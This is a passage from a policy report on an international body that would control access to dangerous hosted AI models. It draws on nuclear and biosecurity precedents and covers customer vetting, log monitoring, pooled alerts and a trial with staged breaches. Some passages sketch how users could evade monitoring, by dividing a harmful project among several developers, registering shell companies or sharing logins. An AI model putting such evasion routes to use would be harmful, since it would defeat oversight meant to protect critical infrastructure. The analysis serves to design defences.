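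The most likely explanation is that the United States had reimposed its own sanctions. A European manufacturer that sold to Iran with the group's approval still risked losing its American customers and banks. Iran's breaches of the deal from 2019 probably made exporters more reluctant too. Although the United States had given up its veto in the group, it could do more to stop sales from outside than it had done with the veto. It would have the same power over an access body that relied on American developers.

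#### A suspension that friends could not veto

The deal also addressed a problem that had weakened the IMF's suspensions, which was that powerful allies could protect a country from penalties. Russia and China could normally veto new Security Council sanctions on Iran, so the negotiators created a procedure known as snapback. Any one of the parties could report "significant non-performance" by Iran, as Security Council Report (2025) explains. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote and so help bring the sanctions back.

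France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. The UN reported that on 19 September only 4 of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while 9 voted against and 2 abstained. The UN's staff treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September. Russia, China and Iran called the move invalid. Iran and Russia argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so could not use the procedure. UN (2025) sets out these claims and notes that the Facilitator, the Council official overseeing the deal, lost his mandate on 18 October.

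The argument was still going on in June 2026. The UN reported that the Council had to vote on whether it could hold a meeting about the subject, and that members complained the revived sanctions committee could not work normally. The reversed vote had prevented a veto, but Russia and China still did not accept the result, and countries that agreed with them had an excuse to ignore the sanctions.

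Snapback was also a very large penalty. The three European governments said Iran had been in severe breach since 2019, but they did not trigger snapback until 2025, shortly before the procedure was due to expire. They had good reasons to wait, including the hope of getting the United States back into the deal. Still, a member whose only possible response to a breach is to end the whole deal will often tolerate the breach.

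An access body could use the reversed vote from the Iran nuclear deal for its most favoured customers. Two members could suspend a large company's access, and the suspension would continue unless three members voted to end it. The company's friends would find it harder to restore its access, but false alarms would do more harm. The founding agreement should name someone outside the membership to rule on whether a suspension followed the procedure. It should also end a member's right to start a suspension when that member leaves, since the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after withdrawing from the deal.

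### Reactors for North Korea

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme. In return, the United States promised two modern power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to deliver the reactors and oil, according to its website. IAEA inspectors were already on site to monitor the freeze, according to an oral history by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories.

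The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1995) made KEDO an intermediary whose work depended on North Korea's compliance. The treaty did not list breaches or penalties. It allowed KEDO to "take appropriate steps" if North Korea broke its promises, which left the board to choose a response in the middle of a crisis.

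The treaty protected KEDO's staff well from government influence but gave the organisation itself little protection. Staff could not take instructions from any government, and members promised not to influence them. But the board, made up of governments, controlled the director and could dismiss him before his term ended. Each member paid what it thought appropriate and could leave on 90 days' notice. Wit (1999) already listed funding shortfalls among KEDO's main problems.

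#### Who really had a vote

At first, the three founders had to agree on everything. The *Protocol Amending the Agreement* (1997) allowed a majority vote when consensus failed and opened the board to other large contributors. The European Union joined that year, so a majority would have meant three of the four members.

On the same day, however, KEDO's founders signed a side agreement, also in "The World and Japan" Database (1997). They promised to seek a consensus among themselves on any draft board decision and then act on that consensus. If they kept that promise, the EU could never cast the deciding vote, and each founder had something close to a veto. An access body could guard against such deals by requiring members to publish any agreement about how they will vote.

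#### Late reactors

KEDO was supposed to finish the first reactor by 2003, but construction had fallen far behind, according to Arms Control Today. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), a memoir by someone who worked at KEDO, describes some of the reasons. Workers had to bring in every pipe and screw by sea to a site that had been scrub and poor farmland. North Korea's electricity grid could not have used the reactors' power without an expensive upgrade. The US Senate still had to approve a nuclear cooperation agreement before key parts could arrive, and the companies that made those parts needed insurance.

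The delay weakened KEDO's threat to withhold the reactors. By 2002 North Korea had received years of oil but no electricity from the reactors, and it had reason to doubt that it ever would, so losing them would be a small punishment. According to the memoir, a nearly finished reactor would have given the members real bargaining power, because Kim Jong Il would have had to choose between electricity and his weapons programme, though nobody can know which he would have chosen.

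#### How it ended

In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme. On 13 November the Bush administration decided to halt oil shipments. KEDO's board met the next day, and the United States pressed the other members to agree to its decision, VOA reported. The board suspended the shipments from December.

North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its frozen facility at Yongbyon. KEDO had enforced its condition, but its members lost the freeze they had been supplying oil to maintain. A defender of the decision could say that continuing the shipments would have shown North Korea that it could cheat without consequences. But the accusation came from the member that most wanted to stop the shipments, and the inspectors at the frozen sites could not have confirmed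 or refuted it because the alleged programme was elsewhere.

The board restrained the United States for a while. The United States repeatedly asked it to end the reactor project, but South Korea resisted, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*. The board instead suspended construction for a year from December 2003, then for another year. Construction could still restart, and KEDO paid to preserve the buildings and equipment in the meantime.

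In September 2005 an American negotiator, Christopher Hill, announced that his government wanted to end KEDO by the end of the year. KEDO's staff had no warning and were still reviewing plans to evacuate their workers from North Korea. The last workers left in January 2006, and the board formally ended the project on 31 May, blaming North Korea's continued failure to keep its promises. According to the memoir, the Bush administration was to blame, and Japan followed it closely and South Korea reluctantly. These explanations are compatible, since North Korea's conduct gave the administration a reason to leave a bargain it had disliked from the start.

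South Korea's resistance delayed the project's legal end by about two and a half years, but nobody built anything in that time. A veto can stop the other members from ending a joint project, but it can't make an unwilling member pay for the project or make that member's parliament approve the next step. An access body would have the same problem if a developer remained a member but stopped giving it new models.

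### Custody, counting and inspection

The nuclear and smallpox bodies could rely on some combination of physical custody, countable goods, and inspectors. A hosted AI model allows a different combination of controls.

| What the body controlled | Who held it | What outsiders could check | How access could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | The IAEA, in a store that Kazakhstan runs | The weight of uranium and where it is | By refusing to release it |
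| Smallpox virus | An American and a Russian laboratory | The collections and the safety of both sites | Only if the holder cooperated |
| Equipment for Iran | The exporter, then Iran | Each item, at its declared location | By refusing the sale |
| Oil and reactors for North Korea | KEDO and its contractors, then North Korea | Oil deliveries, construction and the frozen sites | By stopping shipments or work |
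| A hosted AI model | The developer or its cloud company | Requests and answers, if the developer shares them | By blocking the user |

#### Custody

The IAEA owns its uranium, so it can release some without asking the original supplier. WHO has no such power over the smallpox virus. KEDO also owned its equipment, but in practice this mattered less than the equipment being in North Korea. When work stopped, North Korea said it would take possession of the site and everything on it. KEDO wanted the equipment back and compensation, but the two sides never agreed, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*.

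A hosted model is easier to withdraw than almost anything the four bodies handled, because it never reaches the user's premises. But a joint body would depend on OpenAI to withdraw it, much as WHO depends on the CDC. Splitting the key to the weights among the members would give them some custody of their own, provided OpenAI kept no other copy.

Custody also becomes less useful once other people can make their own copy. Scientists published the smallpox genome decades ago, so a skilled laboratory might be able to rebuild the virus without either stock, though with difficulty. An open-weight model is much easier to copy, because anyone can download it in an afternoon.

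#### Counting

The IAEA's standard measure for dangerous amounts of nuclear material is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which one can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. In October 2024 the agency estimated Iran's enriched uranium at 6,604.4 kilograms, and the European governments could say that the most highly enriched part came to more than four significant quantities. This gave diplomats a specific figure to use in any argument about what to do.

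Nobody has a comparable measure for AI. A developer can count requests, but a firm that sends 50,000 to repair its own software may be harmless, while another could do serious damage with 20. A user can also copy an exploit and use it against a hundred networks, whereas a country can't put the same kilogram of uranium into two reactors. So an access body could not ration attacking power by the tonne, as KEDO rationed oil. It could count simpler things, such as how many networks a firm had permission to test and how many it tested.

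#### Inspection

Nuclear inspectors can work only while the host country lets them in, so inspection has been weakest when members most needed it. North Korea expelled inspectors within weeks of losing its oil shipments. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment, and from February 2021 the agency had to rely partly on Iran's own estimates of its stockpile. After Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025, the agency could no longer verify the stockpile, and by October it had no information on its status.

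Because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, the developer could shut out a joint body's inspectors by withholding some or all of its logs, but a user could not. The developer's deposit should therefore cover missing logs as well as ignored rulings.

Hosted access also makes small penalties possible. France, Germany and Britain had to choose between tolerating Iran's breaches and bringing back all the UN sanctions. KEDO's board could stop the oil shipments or the reactor construction, and either decision put the whole bargain at risk. An access body could withdraw one tool for three days, so its members would have less reason to overlook a first offence.

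## Can an intermediary detect and stop misuse?

Even with complete logs from every developer, an access body would be missing some of what it needs to supervise an untrusted deployer. It would have to know four things:

- who the deployer is, including who owns it
- who its users are
- what they do with the model
- whether anyone has passed the access on

The regional security firm could answer the first question with registration documents. The second is harder because testers change jobs and firms hire contractors. If the body can't tell one user from another, it has to cut off the whole firm for one person's breach. Similarly, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June because it could not separate users by nationality. To avoid this, the firm could attach a code to each request that identifies the user without naming them. To answer the last two questions, the body has to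 monitor firms after admitting them, since a firm that sells its login to a stranger still has the same documents.

Two of the more detailed proposals for checking users come from biology. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

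### Matching the check to the risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts biological tools into four levels by how much they could help someone do harm.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
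| 2, low | A general model of many kinds of sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

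For tools at level 2 and above, hosting lowers the required check by one step, because the host can monitor use and keep safeguards in place. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, or if it can design molecules unlike those in nature or work across many organisms.

Users face more checks as the risk rises. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution. To show a reason for access, they also complete a video call or identity check and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or a relevant employer. For a specific project, the host also reviews funding or oversight documents and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

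The closest equivalent to a project check in security work is the client's letter authorising a test. A reviewer who phoned the power company could catch a forged letter, and could also have found out before the test whether the company meant to include its new substation.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions, particularly over newer ones in poorer countries. One of their interviewees wanted a human to judge each case for this reason. That would help unusual but honest applicants, but well-connected applicants could lobby the reviewer.

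They also expect many developers to struggle with the checks at levels 3 and 4, which take staff and continuing support. Shared platforms could run these checks more efficiently and consistently, which favours a joint body. But foreign users might avoid a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said some scientists fear that revealing their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. The framework is based on interviews and a workshop, so it has no figures on how many bad applicants the checks would stop.

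Researchers have begun to turn NTI's recommendations into software. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that combines its assessment of a biological design with the user's access tier, and refuses some designs regardless of tier. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which suggests a false-refusal rate below about 1% for similar plans. However, all 288 came from three templates, and real research is more varied. Someone must also still assign each user a tier.

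### Three tiers of know-your-customer

Know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts these rules to hosted biological tools in three tiers.

In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or other research institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for the project. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and sets stricter requirements for riskier models. It also refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people and organisations. A start-up without its own oversight could ask an established institution to sponsor it, or pay a third party to vouch for it. An institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users can lose access for all its researchers. That risk gives institutions a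 reason to vet users carefully, but also to keep quiet about a breach they discover before the host does.

The second tier screens the model's output. The host compares each new sequence with known pathogens and harmful functions, and can hold back a worrying result until a person reviews it. Someone developing a flu vaccine may well generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer would let that work continue. The same sequences from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would lead to a closer investigation. This comparison misses designs that don't resemble anything known, which is one reason to check the user as well.

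The third tier monitors each user over time. It triggers a review when a user passes a combined threshold for repeated alerts, odd access patterns and work that does not fit the declared project. A person has to approve any suspension, where possible after consulting the user's institution.

The host sees how a researcher uses the model, while the institution knows whether that use makes sense for their research. An access body may help monitoring most by giving both kinds of evidence to one reviewer, as was also needed in the substation case.

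An intermediary would need enough reviewers to separate real misuse from alerts about honest users, which would make up nearly all of the total. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are misusing a model, and each month the monitoring flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. The reviewers would receive about 208 alerts, of which 8 would be real. At two hours per alert, they would need about 416 hours a month, or between two and three full-time experts. *Closing the implementation gap* raises a similar concern about the EU's Advisory Group on Biosecurity, which would have to monitor 27 countries and need lasting funding and specialists from several fields.

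Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme would not reliably stop a government that can set up a convincing front institution, or a genuine researcher who gradually turns to harmful work. It also doesn't work for models that people can download. It should do better against someone acting alone, who would have trouble finding an institution to vouch for them.

### What the logs show and miss

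A developer's log can record which account sent a request, when it arrived and the model's response. A reviewer can use it to spot a sudden rise in requests, or an account with one named user that is used day and night, perhaps because several people share the login. Several people told Carter and Butchello that even simple monitoring of the number or pattern of requests can detect unusual use.

Logs don't record what a user does with an exploit after receiving it from the model. And if a deployer builds the model into its own service without labelling requests by user, all of its users' requests appear to come from a single customer.

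Investigators can also miss relevant logs. When Anthropic searched records of its own tests for cybersecurity incidents, it overlooked some of the records. It found them in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An outside body that knew the company's systems less well would probably miss more.

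### One project, several developers

A user can also divide a harmful project among developers. Suppose someone asks one developer's model how a power company's control software works, asks a second developer's model to look for flaws in it, and asks a third developer's model to write an exploit. The first two requests look like ordinary study, and the third looks like an approved tester's daily work. Each developer could monitor its own customers perfectly and still miss the project, because it would see only one of the three requests.

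Pooling records also helps when each developer sees a few weak warning signs. Suppose an honest customer sets off an average of two alerts a month at each of five developers, a misuser sets off an average of four at each, and the alerts arrive at random. If each developer reviews anyone with six or more alerts in a month, about 70% of misusers and 8% of honest customers will be reviewed by at least one developer. If a joint body instead adds up the alerts and reviews anyone with 16 or more in a month, it will review about 84% of misusers and 5% of honest customers.

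This works only if the body recognises the same customer at all five developers. A misuser who registers five companies would defeat it, so identity checks have to identify the owners behind each company.

Feldman and colleagues also propose a shared register of suspended users, but it would not reveal a divided project, because nobody has suspended the user yet. They would limit the register to defined categories, such as documented violations of a host's terms and confirmed misrepresentation. This limit protects people from rumours but leaves out the weak signs that matter only in combination.

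Rival developers already share some information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all the industry association's members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling what the agreement should cover. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists possible attackers and signs of a cyberattack among its examples of threats, which is much less information than customers' usage records contain.

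OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect customers who try to copy their models through distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. This suggests that competitors can combine evidence about users when they want to. But the article says US officials estimate that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, so each company has a strong financial reason to help. A developer would gain much less by sharing its suspicions about a paying customer who might attack someone else.

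### Trade secrets, privacy and competition law

If developers exchanged all their records, each would learn who its rivals' customers are and how much they use. The records would also contain the customers' secrets, such as unpatched flaws in a bank's software or a drug company's unpublished designs.

Many customers would prefer the developer to keep no records. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic does not store what the customer sends. That appeals to a hospital, but it makes misuse much harder to discover later. Anthropic could find January's incident in August only because the transcripts still existed. For the most dangerous capabilities, an access body could reasonably require developers to keep records for a year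 and let customers who refuse use a weaker model.

Competition law is a further obstacle, because regulators may suspect that companies exchanging customer information are dividing up the market. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats. A narrow exemption might cover a warning about a known attacker but not routine data on thousands of honest customers.

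The body could avoid much of this by collecting alerts instead of requests. Each developer would send it a coded customer identity, the date, the type of concern and how serious it seemed. Competitors would see none of this, and the body would ask for the underlying records only when a customer's total passed the threshold. This would handle repeated alerts fairly well, but it would miss a project whose separate parts set off no alerts. To find such a project, somebody would have to compare the requests themselves, perhaps inside a secure enclave like the one in the British trial with GPT-2. A system of that kind is unlikely to be ready soon for millions of requests.

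The body should also keep early suspicions separate from confirmed breaches. Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, because a mechanism built for all three can be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. Developers would share fewer suspicions if each one counted as an incident report.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

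When vetting stops at the first organisation, unauthorised people can gain access to a model, as happened to Anthropic in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source.

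According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had found no sign that the problem extended beyond them. Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group was a third-party contractor. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that in the days afterwards it was still unclear which vendor was involved and how far the access went. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

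Anthropic hand-picked its Glasswing partners, but it also uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models. An access body that thoroughly vetted every applicant could still have missed this group, because the weak point was on the supplier's side. The body would need a list of everyone who can access the model, including the developer's vendors and their contractors, and the power to make the developer shorten that list.

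The risk of a leak depends heavily on the length of that list. If each person on it has a 1-in-200 chance of passing on access in a given year, independently of the others, a group of 20 has about a 10% chance of at least one leak. Adding 200 people at vendors raises the chance to about 67%. A body could lower each person's risk with training and security keys, but shortening the list is probably easier.

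### What developers would have to show the body

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, already have to negotiate with developers over what they may see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains |
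|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers | Very little |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | A substantial amount, which can include its own test results and safeguards |
| AL3 | Inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Nearly everything relevant |

One of an access body's two uses for this kind of access would be supervising a security firm. For that, it would need the firm's requests, the answers, the alerts and the names behind the accounts, but not the model's internals. The three levels do not cover this information because they describe access to a model, not to information about its customers.

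To set the criteria for a new capability, however, the body would first have to know how dangerous the model is. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL3 may suit cases where a decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation results. The body's criteria would also depend on such results, but it could ask an experienced evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test the model and report back, so that fewer people would handle the model's internals.

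The body would also need enough time to evaluate models. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days, and that the institute had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models in 2025. If the body began a 20-working-day evaluation only when a model was released, and open-weight models caught up in four months, the evaluation would take up almost a quarter of those four months. Developers would therefore have to give the body access before release.

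Developers might object that outsiders could leak what they learn or unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* argues that security concerns should not block important evaluations. It recommends giving outsiders only the access and data they need, for a limited time, under standards that developers and evaluators share. For example, the body could let two named investigators read one suspect's records for ten days and log everything they read. Developers would need staff to handle requests for access, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person at each company to coordinate them.

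### The body as a target

An access body would be an attractive target for thieves. Its files might show which power companies had serious flaws, which security firms were testing them and which customers were under suspicion. A thief could also use the body's credentials to approve a false applicant, although one stolen key would not be enough if each permission needed three members' signatures.

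Mercor, an intermediary that recruits workers and handles data for AI developers, allegedly had about four terabytes of data stolen, including candidates' personal information, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. If an access body suffered a similar theft, developers could stop sending it the records it needs to monitor anyone.

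A large security budget would not remove the risk. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), which relies on a single source, reports that outside researchers found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours in October. Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before the researchers reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations or model weights. A new body with a few dozen staff should expect somebody to get in eventually.

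The body's best protection against theft is to hold less data. Developers could keep the full records under a contract that forbids early deletion, while the body held only coded alerts and its own decisions. A thief would learn much less, but the body would depend more on developers to preserve evidence that might embarrass them. To detect tampering, it could ask each developer to deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it will no longer match the logs if anyone alters or deletes an entry.

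### A trial with known breaches

Developers and a joint body could run a six-month trial to test whether the body detects misuse better than a developer does. The organisers would know the right answer to every case, but the reviewers would not.

The organisers would first send in invented applicants. Some would meet the published criteria, and others would have one planted defect, such as a hidden owner, a forged client letter or an institution that exists only on paper. If the reviewers admitted none of 60 defective applicants, the true rate of wrongful admission could still be about 5%. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, the organisers would need about 300 defective applicants, again with none admitted. They would also have to count how many sound applicants the reviewers rejected, since a body could otherwise pass the test by rejecting everyone.

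Next, volunteers at approved firms would commit 40 planned breaches on networks built for the trial. A tester might work on an address outside the client's letter, lend a login to an unapproved colleague, or divide a project among three developers. Biological tests could use harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Other volunteers would do unusual but permitted work, to measure how often the reviewers suspended honest users and how long those users waited to regain access.

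The same breaches would go to each developer working alone and to the body with pooled alerts. For both, the organisers would record:

- how many breaches the reviewers detected
- the time from the breach to the first alert
- the time from that alert to suspension, including any vote by the members
- how many further requests the user sent in the meantime

If the developers caught 20 of the 40 and the body caught 30, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. In the Mythos case, Bloomberg reported that access after two weeks, which gives a rough limit for how long the body should take to notice a shared login.

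A few of the staged breaches should come from large customers that a member of the body would like to keep, and only the customers' senior managers should know about the plan. The organisers could then see whether the body suspended those customers as quickly and for as long as it suspended small firms.

Volunteers would probably be less patient and less inventive than real attackers, so the trial would overstate how much misuse either side could catch, but comparing the two sides would still be informative. If the developers did as well alone on everything except divided projects, they could keep the monitoring and send the body only coded alerts. If they detected breaches faster but were slower to suspend important customers, the body should leave detection to them and take over the decision to suspend.
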